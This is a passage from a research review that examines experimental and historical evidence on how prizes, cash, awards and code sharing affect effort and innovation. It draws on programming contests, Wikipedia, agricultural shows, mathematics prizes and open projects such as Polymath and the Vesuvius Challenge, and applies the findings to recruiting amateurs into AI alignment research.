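Neither of these experiments had a group that competed without prize money. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012) included one in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*. They worked with TopCoder, a platform that produces software by holding contests among its members. Over ten days, 1,040 programmers worked on an algorithm for NASA that would choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions. The kit had to be small and light but hold enough supplies to make a medical evacuation unlikely.

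The organisers placed entrants in virtual rooms of 20. In some rooms everyone competed individually, and in others four teams of five competed against each other. Some rooms, chosen at random, had a $1,000 prize to divide among the top five individuals or the members of the winning team. The others had no prize of their own, but the best entry in the whole contest would win $1,000 and access to a Space Shuttle launch.

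Cash added 9.1 hours of work per person in the individual rooms (standard error 1.85) and 9.9 hours in the team rooms (standard error 1.48), compared with an average of 10.5 hours across the whole experiment. A $1,000 prize in an individual room therefore bought about 182 extra hours, at roughly $5.50 an hour. If 20 equal entrants valued their time at $30 an hour, the Tullock model would predict only about 1.6 hours from each. The programmers came from many countries, so some probably valued their time at much less than $30, and the money may also have made winning feel more important.

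Participants reported their own hours. Boudreau and Lakhani counted people who didn't answer the survey as having worked zero hours, after an assistant contacted 100 of them and found that each had spent less than an hour on the problem. But the extra time seems to have been useful. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, a later paper on the experiment found that cash doubled problem-solving performance.

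TopCoder members worked much harder when there was a prize, although they had joined a platform for competitive programming and many presumably enjoyed it. This is evidence against the view that money puts off enthusiasts. But they were used to a commercial platform. Offering cash on a forum where people have always written for nothing is a bigger change, and the NASA contest didn't test that.

Boudreau and Lakhani also tested the effect of letting people choose how they compete. They paired programmers of nearly equal skill and asked one member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or in a team. That person got their choice, and the other was assigned to the same format without being asked. Among those competing alone, the people who had chosen to do so worked 14.9 hours, compared with 6.6 for their matched counterparts, a difference of 8.3 hours (standard error 1.75). In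 teams the figures were 11.6 and 9.0 hours, and the difference of 2.6 (standard error 1.47) could be due to chance.

For people who wanted to compete alone, getting their preferred format increased effort nearly as much as the cash did, and it cost the sponsor almost nothing. People may have worked harder simply because someone had asked them what they wanted. Boudreau and Lakhani checked this using the programmers who had no preference, and estimated the effect of being asked at about zero. But the standard error was 4.4 hours, so being asked could account for most of the gain. The entrants also chose only between working alone and working in a team, and letting an amateur choose the research question might have a larger or smaller effect.

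The later paper found that the gain from choice came entirely from longer hours, according to the Innovation Growth Lab. Grouping people by skill raised performance by only about 5%, and only when they could compete for cash.

The strength and number of rivals also affect performance. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) used data on 2,775 contestants randomly assigned to rivals in 755 programming contests. Most contestants did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better, as in Körpeoğlu and Cho's corrected model. A sponsor who hopes to train beginners therefore has a reason to keep groups small, or at least to let beginners compete against each other.

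### Sharing work before the deadline

Alignment researchers often post half-finished ideas on forums, while contest entrants have a reason to keep theirs secret. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, compared sharing unfinished work with keeping it secret. They recruited 733 TopCoder members for a two-week contest to write an algorithm that annotates genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School. The platform automatically scored each submission for speed and accuracy.

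The experiment randomly assigned people of similar skill to three groups. In the first, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, everyone in the group could see each submission as soon as it was made. The third group worked in secret for the first week and shared everything in the second week. When people shared code, half the prize money went to the highest scorers and half to the people whose earlier work the highest scorers had credited.

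| | Secret | Secret, then shared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing led to less work and a much better winner. Nearly everyone who submitted in the sharing group had looked at other people's code, and they examined 34 earlier solutions on average. They then improved the promising ones, while the secret group kept trying different approaches. Participants in the sharing group also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 compared with 14.1, although only about 60% answered that question. The 90th-percentile score was 94 with sharing and 47 without, but the medians were almost the same.

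The experiment's weakness is that it had only one group under each rule, and people who can read each other's code don't produce independent results. If one exceptional programmer is assigned by chance to the sharing group and posts an excellent solution early, everyone else's score can rise. The mixed group gives some reassurance, since its counts and best score fall between those of the other two, but it is also a single group. Boudreau and Lakhani treat the lower participation under sharing as statistically significant. However, a simple comparison of 46 out of 245 with 33 out of 244 gives a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 12, so the drop might be chance.

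Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that sharing generally produces better solutions. They expect the same trade-off in other contests, with sharing helping people build on good work but weakening the incentive to enter and narrowing the search. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that sharing is probably more useful when a workable solution already exists, and that secrecy until the end may be better when nobody has one. On that advice, a contest for new ideas about alignment might keep entries private at first, and a contest to improve an existing method for detecting deception might publish them as they arrive. But entrants need a way to tell which shared idea is best. The genetics contest scored every submission, whereas in an essay contest people might just converge on whatever they thought the judges would like.

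### Awards for established and new contributors

Wikipedia is a better model for unpaid work, because its editors are volunteers and most write under pseudonyms. They can thank each other with "barnstars", small images posted with a message on the recipient's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) gave barnstars to a random selection of the site's most productive editors. The recipients then edited substantially more than similar editors who hadn't received one, and were also more likely to receive further barnstars from other members of the community.

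In *No Praise without Effort* (2014), Restivo and van de Rijt extended the test to editors with different levels of activity. Only the most active did more work after an award, although the less active had more room to increase their editing. The award may even have made the less active editors more likely to leave.

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested whether recognition keeps newcomers active on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many new editors soon after they joined. Gallus randomly chose some newcomers to receive a symbolic award from the community. The award carried no money and, because the editors used pseudonyms, was unlikely to help their careers. Recipients were more likely to remain active the next month, and the effect was still detectable a year later.

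In these experiments, recognition led established editors to produce more and made newcomers more likely to stay, but the evidence for occasional contributors is discouraging. One possible explanation is that newcomers are still deciding whether they belong, so a welcome from the community may persuade them that they do, while someone who has edited once a month for years has already decided how much to do. The studies also differed in who gave the awards, so the contrast between them could have other causes.

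These awards thanked people for something they had already done, while the San Diego emails went to people who might not have started. That could explain why the awards did better, but nobody randomised the two treatments in the same place. More editing is also not the same as better research. A useful edit can take five minutes, and another volunteer can check it almost as fast. An award might keep an amateur posting about alignment without improving the posts.

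### Small payments and later interest

Very small payments can reduce effort. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) asked students to answer questions from an aptitude test. Depending on their group, students received nothing, a tiny amount, a moderate amount or a larger amount for each correct answer. Those on the tiny payment got fewer answers right than those paid nothing per answer, while those on the higher rates did better than both. In a second experiment, pupils went door to door collecting for charity. Those on a small commission collected less than unpaid volunteers. Those on a larger commission collected more than those on the small one, but no more than the volunteers.

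The charity result is more worrying for AI risk, because people who think the problem is important resemble charity collectors more than test-takers. A $20 honorarium for a forum post could make the author feel underpaid for something they had been glad to do for free. The NASA prize was also small, averaging $50 per person, but each entrant was competing for up to $500. Entrants don't seem to have regarded a chance of $500 as a $50 wage.

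All of these experiments measured work while the reward was still available. Psychologists have more often studied what happens after the reward ends. In a typical experiment, students work on an enjoyable puzzle, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then leaves the room, and an observer records how long each student keeps playing without a reward.

In a 1999 meta-analysis of many such studies, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner found that people who had expected a tangible reward for doing an interesting task, finishing it or doing it well spent less free time on it later. Unexpected rewards did no detectable harm, and praise increased interest, as their theory predicts. Judy Cameron and colleagues disputed how general the harm was. Their meta-analyses included dull tasks, for which rewards could increase interest, but Deci and his co-authors replied that dull tasks were irrelevant.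 Cameron and colleagues also argued that the harm on interesting tasks depended on how the reward was tied to performance.

The two sides disagree less about amateur research than about rewards in general. Amateurs already find the work interesting, and both sides accept that some expected rewards can reduce interest in such tasks. Neither side can say how much this matters outside a laboratory. Someone who has studied alignment for three years has friends in the field and a reputation to keep, so they have more to lose by stopping than a student who abandons a puzzle after a few minutes. The NASA experiment doesn't settle the matter because it measured hours only during the contest, and a prize could increase someone's work then but reduce it afterwards.

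### From software contests to alignment research

The contests above lasted between 54 hours and 15 weeks, but an alignment project can take a year. In San Diego, where students had 15 weeks, 91% of those who signed up submitted nothing. In the weekend contest in Mexico, about 68% of individuals and teams submitted nothing. The contests differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to length, but a longer project with no payment along the way probably won't have a lower drop-out rate. An organiser who needs 20 finished entries from a long contest should probably plan for at least 200 sign-ups.

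TopCoder's members could also submit code and learn within moments whether it was better than their last attempt. Extra hours were likely to be productive because people could see their mistakes. Someone who writes a conceptual essay about alignment may wait two months for a verdict, and another expert might have reached the opposite one. The results for cash and sharing therefore apply best to alignment work that entrants can test themselves, such as finding a hidden trigger in a tampered model, and are much weaker evidence about whether a prize will improve an argument.

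The finding about novelty also needs care when applied to alignment. In Mexico, the judges compared each entry with products already on the market and separately scored whether it worked. Alignment judges can easily recognise an unfamiliar proposal, but they often can't tell whether it would work. A large single prize might therefore attract bold ideas that no one can reliably choose among.

The contest experiments also stopped collecting data at or shortly after the deadline, and nobody reported whether the seven induced students who submitted an app in San Diego ever designed another. Gallus followed her newcomers for a year, so her experiment is the better guide to whether people stay, although it involved no research.

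The participants in these experiments all worked before language models could write a passable app or essay on request. If Graff Zivin and Lyons repeated their experiment now, many more of the students who joined for the $100 might submit something, because they could produce an entry in an afternoon. The submission rate would be a much weaker measure of how many of them had become interested in the problem.

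## Historical and statistical records of prizes in other fields

The longest contest in the previous section ran for 15 weeks and produced 17 entries. Historical records cover decades and thousands of people, but no sponsor in them chose at random what to reward. Sponsors prefer subjects that already look promising, which might have grown just as fast without a prize. A historical study is therefore only as reliable as its comparison group, which should consist of subjects or people that looked equally promising beforehand but won nothing.

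### A century of farm machinery

From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave prizes for new machinery at its annual shows. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could win cash and which could win medals. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 98 shows. They sorted the entries into 12 kinds of technology and compared each kind across years when the society offered more or less for it. They also allowed for long-run trends and events that affected every kind at once.

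Doubling the cash on offer was associated with 7% more entrants, and each additional medal with 12% more. An additional gold medal was associated with 53% more, but that estimate shrank and lost statistical significance once Brunt and his co-authors controlled for cash, which the society often offered alongside gold medals. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their value. Doubling the number while holding the average value constant was associated with 23% more entrants, whereas raising the average value was associated with slightly fewer. The contest in Mexico could not have shown such an effect on entry, because its entrants had already signed up.

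The cash prize was worth only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even winners didn't recover their costs. Manufacturers entered because farmers trusted the society's judgment and bought the machines it honoured. Alignment researchers have no product to sell, so a medal would have to impress employers or funders instead.

Farmers trusted the medals because the society tested the machines. Its engineers built an instrument to measure how hard a plough was to pull, and judges tried reapers on working farms at harvest time. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal offered for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year. At the time, the society offered five to ten awards a year with an average cash prize of about £50, so judging cost at least four times as much as the prizes. A sponsor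 who wants to award cheap but respected medals for alignment research should likewise expect judging to cost several times as much as the prizes.

To discourage frivolous entries, the society charged non-members five shillings to enter and refunded the money if the judges considered the entry new, whether or not it worked. A refundable fee might be useful again now that anyone can generate an essay in minutes, although it would also put off people with little money.

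### Did the medals produce more inventions?

More entries don't necessarily mean more inventions, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. They found no detectable effect of prizes on patents over the whole century, or from 1853 to 1880, when patent fees didn't change. They detected an effect only from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle. It rewarded machines for tillage and drainage one year, those for growing and harvesting crops the next, and those for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. These years provide the study's best evidence because the society could not direct its prizes to whichever machines were improving fastest.

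During the rotation, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in the same category, and a gold medal with 12 to 16% more. Doubling the cash was associated with an increase of less than 1%. Brunt and his co-authors also counted the patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, since owners were more likely to renew valuable patents. An additional medal was associated with 18% more renewed patents and a gold medal with 23% more, though both estimates were sensitive to whether the analysis controlled for cash.

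A fixed rotation lets inventors plan ahead, which can make it look as if a prize led to extra inventions. Suppose inventors would normally patent 100 harvesting machines a year, or 300 over a three-year cycle. If five inventors in each of the two off years wait for the prize year, the counts become 95, 95 and 110. The prize year then has 16% more patents than each of the others, which matches the highest estimate for a gold medal, but the total is still 300. Brunt and his co-authors acknowledge this problem and add that inventors may have patented more of their existing ideas because they were about to show them to competitors. But their method also misses unpatented inventions and patents from other years, so the true effect could be larger than they estimate.

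Inventors could also have switched from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those changed category. The 2011 paper reports no sign that prizes made switching more likely, and concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the rise in patents. However, the abstract of the published journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), attributes part of the rise to redirection.

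Most surprisingly, among people who patented farm machinery but never entered the contests, a gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents, a larger increase than among all inventors. Brunt and his co-authors think these inventors learned from the schedule which problems were worth solving. But something else may have increased renewed patents in those categories in the same years. The society also announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, so a few unusual years could produce a large estimate.

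The sheaf-binding medal also shows how hard it is to tell from a winning entry whether the prize caused the work. The society finally awarded it in 1878 to an improved machine by Cyrus McCormick, a leading American maker of reapers. Yet the society's own representative had seen McCormick's machines bind corn automatically at an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876, before the society offered the medal. The prize may have hastened the improvements or brought the machine to England sooner, but it did not create the idea. Some prizes are never won. Nesta, a British charity, records that in 1852 the society offered £1,000 for an affordable substitute for Peruvian guano, then a valued fertiliser, and never found one.

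Prize rules also affect who enters. The agricultural society accepted patented machines, but the Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its prizes between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable items typically patented them and ignored the prizes. A contest that bars published work could lose strong alignment papers in the same way, since many authors would rather publish.

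Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, is sceptical of prizes in general. Using British, French and American records that include ordinary inventors as well as famous ones, she found that prize systems suffered from flaws in design and practice, including arbitrary and biased decisions. Some of these flaws may be unavoidable when a committee replaces the market. A patent's owner still has to find customers, but doesn't depend on the taste of a single committee.

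### Publicity and the growth of scientific topics

Medals might also attract people by drawing attention to a subject. *Prizes, publicity and patents* (Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, 2013) studies the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851, where winners received medals but no money. According to Challenge Works, it found that patenting rose 40% in technologies that won medals, compared with entries that did not. Moser and Nicholas attribute the increase mainly to publicity. Prize money can't explain it, but good judges would also have chosen technologies in which patenting was about to rise anyway. The exhibition had no rotation of prizes to help separate that effect from publicity.

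Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, looked for a similar effect in modern science. Their sample covers 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and 11,539 associated topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that were not associated with a prize. The matched topics had grown at nearly the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations and new authors.

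Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were ahead on every measure:

| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Authors who stayed in the topic | 55% |
| New authors | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% |

About 46% of the new authors were publishing their first paper. If a matched topic attracted 100 new authors in a year, a prizewinning topic would attract about 137, of whom about 63 would be new to research. This is the best large-scale evidence that recognition is associated with an influx of newcomers, although they were mostly starting scientific careers rather than doing research in their spare time.

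The matching is careful, but a committee can know things that ten years of publication counts do not show. Its members may have read a result that is about to open up a subject, or noticed that the best doctoral students are moving there. Jin and his co-authors describe their findings as statistical associations and say that a firm causal conclusion may have to wait for better data. They did test one rival explanation, that funding increased after the prize, but found that it stayed flat across 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Results also varied widely around the average, and only 60% of the winning topics outgrew their matched topics.

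They also defined a prizewinning topic broadly, as any topic on which the winner had already published at least ten papers. That gives about four topics per award, some of which may have had little to do with why the award was given. Growth was larger when the winner had started work on the topic recently and when the prize was specific to one discipline. Prize money mattered less, predicting only 1.9% more growth in citations. A yearly award for recent alignment work fits this pattern better than a lifetime achievement award.

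Some of the new authors must have come from other topics. If ten scientists leave a matched topic for the winning one, the gap between the two widens by 20, though the discipline gains nobody. Jin and colleagues found no abnormal change in the matched topics, which makes a large distortion of this kind less likely. A sponsor who thinks too few people study AI risk might be happy to redirect researchers from elsewhere, but gains much less if those researchers leave one useful alignment problem for another.

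Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes, describes several of these findings more confidently than the researchers do. In its guide, it says that Jin and his co-authors demonstrate that prizes accelerate the growth of topics, and that the farm study establishes a causal relationship. It also says that doubling the number of farm prizes brought 33% more entrants, compared with 23% in the 2011 working paper; the journal article may have revised the figure. But it admits that few studies have tested convincingly whether the inventions would have appeared without the prize. The newest studies on the guide's list date from 2021. In one of them, a doctoral thesis, K. Sigurdson found that researchers who took part in a 2005 contest for driverless vehicles formed 31% more new collaborations afterwards, often with people from other disciplines.

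### What Fields medallists did next

John Charles Fields proposed the Fields Medal in the hope that it would encourage further work by the winners and renewed effort by everyone else. The International Congress of Mathematicians now awards it every four years to between two and four mathematicians under 40. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) tested whether the medal encouraged winners to do further work.

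They compared medallists with "contenders", who had won at least one of six other major mathematics prizes but not the Fields Medal. Luck often separated the two groups. According to his obituary in the *New York Times*, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later. The mathematician Robert Langlands wrote that Harish-Chandra lost his chance in 1958 because a committee member wrongly associated him with a French school of mathematics and didn't want two winners from it.

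Fields medallists and contenders published at similar rates until the year of the award. The medallists then published less and received fewer citations than the contenders. About half of the fall in output came from medallists trying unfamiliar fields, sometimes outside pure mathematics, where each paper took longer. Borjas and Doran attribute the rest to a wealth effect, in which winners can do less because the medal brings prestige and better-paid opportunities.

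The comparison could make the medal look more harmful than it is. Borjas and Doran identified some of the contenders by their Abel or Wolf prizes, which usually honour people near the end of their careers. Those contenders qualify partly because they did outstanding work over a lifetime, whereas a medallist who stopped doing research at 40 stays in the sample. Borjas and Doran also cite a study of the John Bates Clark Medal for young economists in which winners became more productive, so productivity doesn't always fall after a prize.

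Even if the fall is real, the medal wasn't necessarily wasted, because a mathematician who leaves a familiar subject may do more valuable work in an unfamiliar one. AI risk is one of the fields that might benefit. But while an award may attract other people to a subject, it may also free the winner to leave, so a sponsor who wants more research from a particular amateur shouldn't assume that an award will produce it.

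### Outsiders who solve stated problems

Companies sometimes publish technical problems that their own laboratories can't solve and pay anyone who can. Lars Bo Jeppesen, Karim Lakhani and two co-authors studied 166 of these problems in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*. According to Challenge Works' summary, outsiders solved about 30% of them, or roughly 50. People from other fields were the most likely to produce winning solutions, because they brought methods that specialists had overlooked.

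This is encouraging for amateurs, but companies had already removed the problems their own specialists could solve. Suppose a company's chemists can solve 80 out of 100 problems, while physicists, using different methods, can solve 30. The company publishes only the 20 its chemists couldn't solve. Other chemists with the same training will probably fail too, whereas physicists might solve six. The physicists look better on the published problems even though they would solve far fewer of the full 100.

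Alignment differs because so few people have worked on it. Many of its open questions have never been tried by a team of specialists, so a specialist may still be the best person to start. Outsiders should have the greatest advantage on questions where specialists have made a serious attempt and got stuck. The companies could also test a chemical solution from an unexpected source, which is rarely possible with a proposal for aligning advanced AI.

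Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied how many competitors a sponsor should admit. Using records of 9,661 software contests, they found that average performance tended to fall as the number of competitors rose, but the chance of at least one exceptional solution increased. The second effect was stronger when a problem drew on several fields of knowledge, and larger contests then produced better winners. When a problem drew on only one field, adding competitors made the results worse.

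A falling average could mean that people work less when they have more rivals, or that large contests attract weaker entrants. The later study that assigned programmers to rivals at random supports the first explanation. For alignment, the results favour open entry for a problem that might need several fields, such as cryptography and machine learning, and a small invited group for a routine improvement to an existing tool.

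Outsiders sometimes invest far more than a prize is worth. Luciano Kay studied the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a reusable private spacecraft that could carry people to the edge of space twice in two weeks. Of its 26 teams, 18 came from outside the usual industry. The Tullock model predicts that 26 equal teams would spend about $9.6 million in total, but these teams spent more than $100 million. Besides the prize money, they wanted publicity, credibility and future business, and the winner soon secured a contract worth $250 million. A $20,000 essay prize offers no comparable market, so its sponsor shouldn't expect entrants together to spend ten times the prize.

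### What 1,000 newcomers might contribute

A company with a stated problem needs only one person to solve it, but a research field also needs people who keep contributing. Henry Sauermann and Chiara Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists classify images and other data. Most volunteers contributed only once, and a small minority who returned did most of the work.

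The table uses invented numbers to show what such an uneven distribution would mean for a scheme that attracts 1,000 newcomers.

| Newcomers | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute once | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Return a few times | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Become regulars | 90 | 30 | 2,700 |
| Become very committed | 10 | 400 | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.4 on average | 8,400 |

The most active 10% of the first 1,000 newcomers do 80% of the work, and ten people do almost half of it. Newcomers give 8.4 hours on average, but most give only one. If two of the ten very committed people leave because they can't afford to continue, the scheme loses 800 hours, more than all 700 one-time visitors contribute. Replacing those hours would take about 95 more newcomers like the first 1,000, or about 180 if a prize attracted only people who never became very committed.

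Deciding when to give feedback is harder. Giving each of 1,000 newcomers half an hour of an expert's time takes 500 hours, of which 350 go to people who never return. Waiting until someone's second contribution cuts the total to 150 hours. But early encouragement may make people more likely to return, as it did for new Wikipedia editors in Gallus's experiment. If an hour of an expert's time is worth five of a newcomer's, early feedback has to produce 1,750 hours of extra work to justify the additional 350 hours. That would require about five more very committed people, or about 60 more regulars, from the 700 who would otherwise have left.

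Hours are a reasonable measure of output when volunteers classify galaxies, because each classification is worth about the same, but they are a poor measure of research. A visitor who comes once with the right technique can contribute more than a regular who writes a dozen weak essays, and an organiser who supports only people who return will miss that visitor.

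## Open research projects that relied on amateurs

Zooniverse volunteers classify images for scientists who have already chosen the question and the method. A few other projects have asked the public to do the research itself. In the Polymath Project, people worked on open mathematical problems in blog comments. The Busy Beaver Challenge settled an old question about very simple computer programs. The Vesuvius Challenge paid people to read Roman scrolls that nobody can safely unroll, and the ARC Prize pays for software that solves visual puzzles designed to be hard for AI. These four are famous because they achieved something, and plenty of open projects fail unreported, so they are better evidence of how outsiders succeed than of how often they do.

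| | Polymath | Busy Beaver | Vesuvius | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Mostly professional mathematicians | Mostly programmers and students | Students, programmers and engineers | Hobbyists, researchers and company teams |
| What they were offered | Discussion and shared credit | Discussion and authorship | $700,000, plus smaller progress prizes | $1 million in 2025, mostly for reaching 85% |
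| How work was checked | Participants read each other's comments | Independent reproduction, then a proof-checking program | Experts on papyri read the recovered text | Automatic scoring on hidden puzzles |
| What was achieved | Several new theorems, and several stalled projects | The fifth busy beaver number | Over 2,000 characters of one scroll | A best score of 24% in 2025 |
| Who did most of it | A small core | About 20 people | Three students, using others' published work | A few experienced teams |

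### Polymath

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem if each person contributed a little. He and Terence Tao, both Fields medallists, then opened their blogs to anyone who wanted to try. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) describes the first target, an elementary proof of a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns many-dimensional noughts and crosses. The rules discouraged people from working alone for long without reporting back, because Gowers wanted the quick exchange of half-formed ideas that two mathematicians have at a blackboard.

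After 37 days Gowers thought the group had probably solved the problem. By then 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments. One of them, Jason Dyer, was a high-school teacher, but most were professional mathematicians. Anyone could comment, but few amateurs knew enough mathematics to follow the discussion. The organisers also ran "mini-polymaths" on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which need no advanced knowledge but already have known solutions. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) analysed one in which 27 participants solved the problem in 74 minutes with 174 comments.

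The best-known amateur result connected with Polymath came from Aubrey de Grey, who is known for his work on ageing and was working alone. In 2018 he proved that at least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The sixteenth Polymath project then set out to simplify his proof. Polymath did little to find or train amateurs, but it gave de Grey a group of people ready to build on his work.

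Occasional participants may still have helped. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), a statistical study of the projects, found that the most productive members contributed more when occasional participants were present. A newcomer's question might prompt an expert to try something new. But an exciting week on a project would also attract occasional participants and keep the experts busy, producing the same pattern.

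Polymath's eighth project built on Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart, and helped reduce that bound to 246. But its retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), notes that several other Polymath projects started with as much activity and then stalled, when their first ideas ran into obstacles and too few people stayed involved. A project that pays nobody has no obvious way to keep people involved when progress slows.

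### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a short table of rules. Some machines eventually stop, and others run for ever. The fifth busy beaver number is the most steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found such a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the maximum, someone had to show that every other machine of this size either stops within that many steps or never stops.

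Tristan Stérin opened a website for the problem in 2022. Removing duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to settle, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025). Contributors wrote "deciders", programs that each prove whether the machines in a family stop. One person could write a decider in any programming language without waiting for anyone else, and the website's count of undecided machines showed how much work remained.

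At first the group accepted a decider only if its author supplied a written proof that it worked and someone else independently reproduced its results. Then, in spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step, so people could believe the result without knowing who mxdys was. mxdys drew on two years of the group's work and added many new ideas. The proof has more than 27,000 lines, but anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file to see what it proves, and a 13-core computer can check the rest in about 45 minutes.

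In an earlier attempt, Georgi Georgiev published a program in 2003 that appeared to settle all but 43 of the machines. Its roughly 6,000 lines of code were undocumented, so other people found the results very hard to confirm. Two decades later, the Busy Beaver group simplified one of his techniques and used it to settle 99.87% of the machines that don't simply loop. Georgiev's work was valuable, but others could not rely on it until they had a practical way to check it.

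Most contributors had no academic affiliation and either worked in software or were students. The website had more than 45,000 visitors. About 1,300 people joined the group's server on Discord, a chat platform, and about 400 of them posted messages. The final paper has only 19 named authors. Two of them, Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen, provided the proofs for 12 of the 13 machines that no decider could settle. Effort on Zooniverse is also concentrated among a small share of volunteers.

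The ratio would be a misleading recruitment target, because some members joined to watch after the press reported the result, and some authors had studied the problem long before the website existed. The group also lost people it might have kept. Many newcomers said the volume of unsorted discussion overwhelmed them, and the project came to depend on "research maintainers" who kept track of what everyone had learned.

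### The Vesuvius Challenge

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned a library in Herculaneum to charcoal, and the surviving scrolls crumble if anyone tries to unroll them. The computer scientist Brent Seales had X-rayed several, but the ink was almost invisible in the scans. In 2023 he and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, offered $700,000 to the first team to recover four passages of at least 140 characters each by the end of the year.

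The Vesuvius organisers added smaller prizes during the year and required the winners to publish their methods, to stop competitors from keeping their discoveries secret. Programmers in the genetics contest had similarly worked in secret for a week before sharing their code, but the Vesuvius entrants alternated between secret work and sharing several times.

Later winners used the work of earlier ones. Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur with a doctorate in physics, noticed a faint crackled texture in the scans where there was ink. Luke Farritor, an undergraduate, trained a model to look for that texture and won $40,000 for finding the first letters. Youssef Nader, a doctoral student, found the same word by another method. Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, a student who had won prizes for software that traces the layers of papyrus. In February 2024 the three received the main prize.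 They had recovered more than 2,000 characters, from about 5% of the scroll.

None of the three was an expert on ancient texts, which supports the idea that outsiders can contribute useful methods. But they depended on experts to check the result, since a model trained to find ink can also detect it where there is none. The organisers also hired people to trace papyrus layers by hand, because every team needed this tedious work done but had little reason to do it for its rivals.

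### The ARC Prize

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered a $20,000 ARC contest in 2020, 1,430 entered in 2024, when the prizes exceeded $1 million, and 1,455 entered in 2025.

Prize money therefore rose about fiftyfold between 2020 and 2024, while the number of teams rose by 57%. At the farm-machinery study's estimate of 7% more entrants for each doubling of the cash, the number of teams would have risen by just under 50%. The two percentages may be close by coincidence, because public interest in AI also grew enormously over the period and most of the money depended on a score that nobody reached. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists the 2025 prize money as $700,000 for reaching 85% accuracy, $125,000 in guaranteed prizes, and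 $175,000 in reserve.

The organisers aimed the contest at individuals and small teams, but a team from the chip maker NVIDIA won in 2025 with a score of 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the team's prize as $25,000. Second place went to the ARChitects, who won in 2024, and third to MindsAI, another returning team. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledges several people from earlier contests whose published work helped newcomers catch up quickly. Prizes brought in many teams, but most of the top places went to people who already had experience or a job in the field.

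Checking entries takes the organisers very little work because software scores each one on hidden puzzles. It posts a provisional result, so teams can keep improving. In 2025 teams made 15,154 submissions, about ten each. Teams learn their final score only after they publish their code. In 2024 MindsAI had the highest score but chose not to publish, which gave up its claim to a prize. It published its code in 2025.

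Sharing may also have narrowed the search, as it did in the genetics contest. The 2020 winner tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules, and most entrants did something similar for the next three years. The 2024 breakthrough came from a different approach, in which a model keeps training on each new puzzle as it tries to solve it.

### Amateurs with AI models: the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The executive deleted the announcement, although finding forgotten papers is useful.

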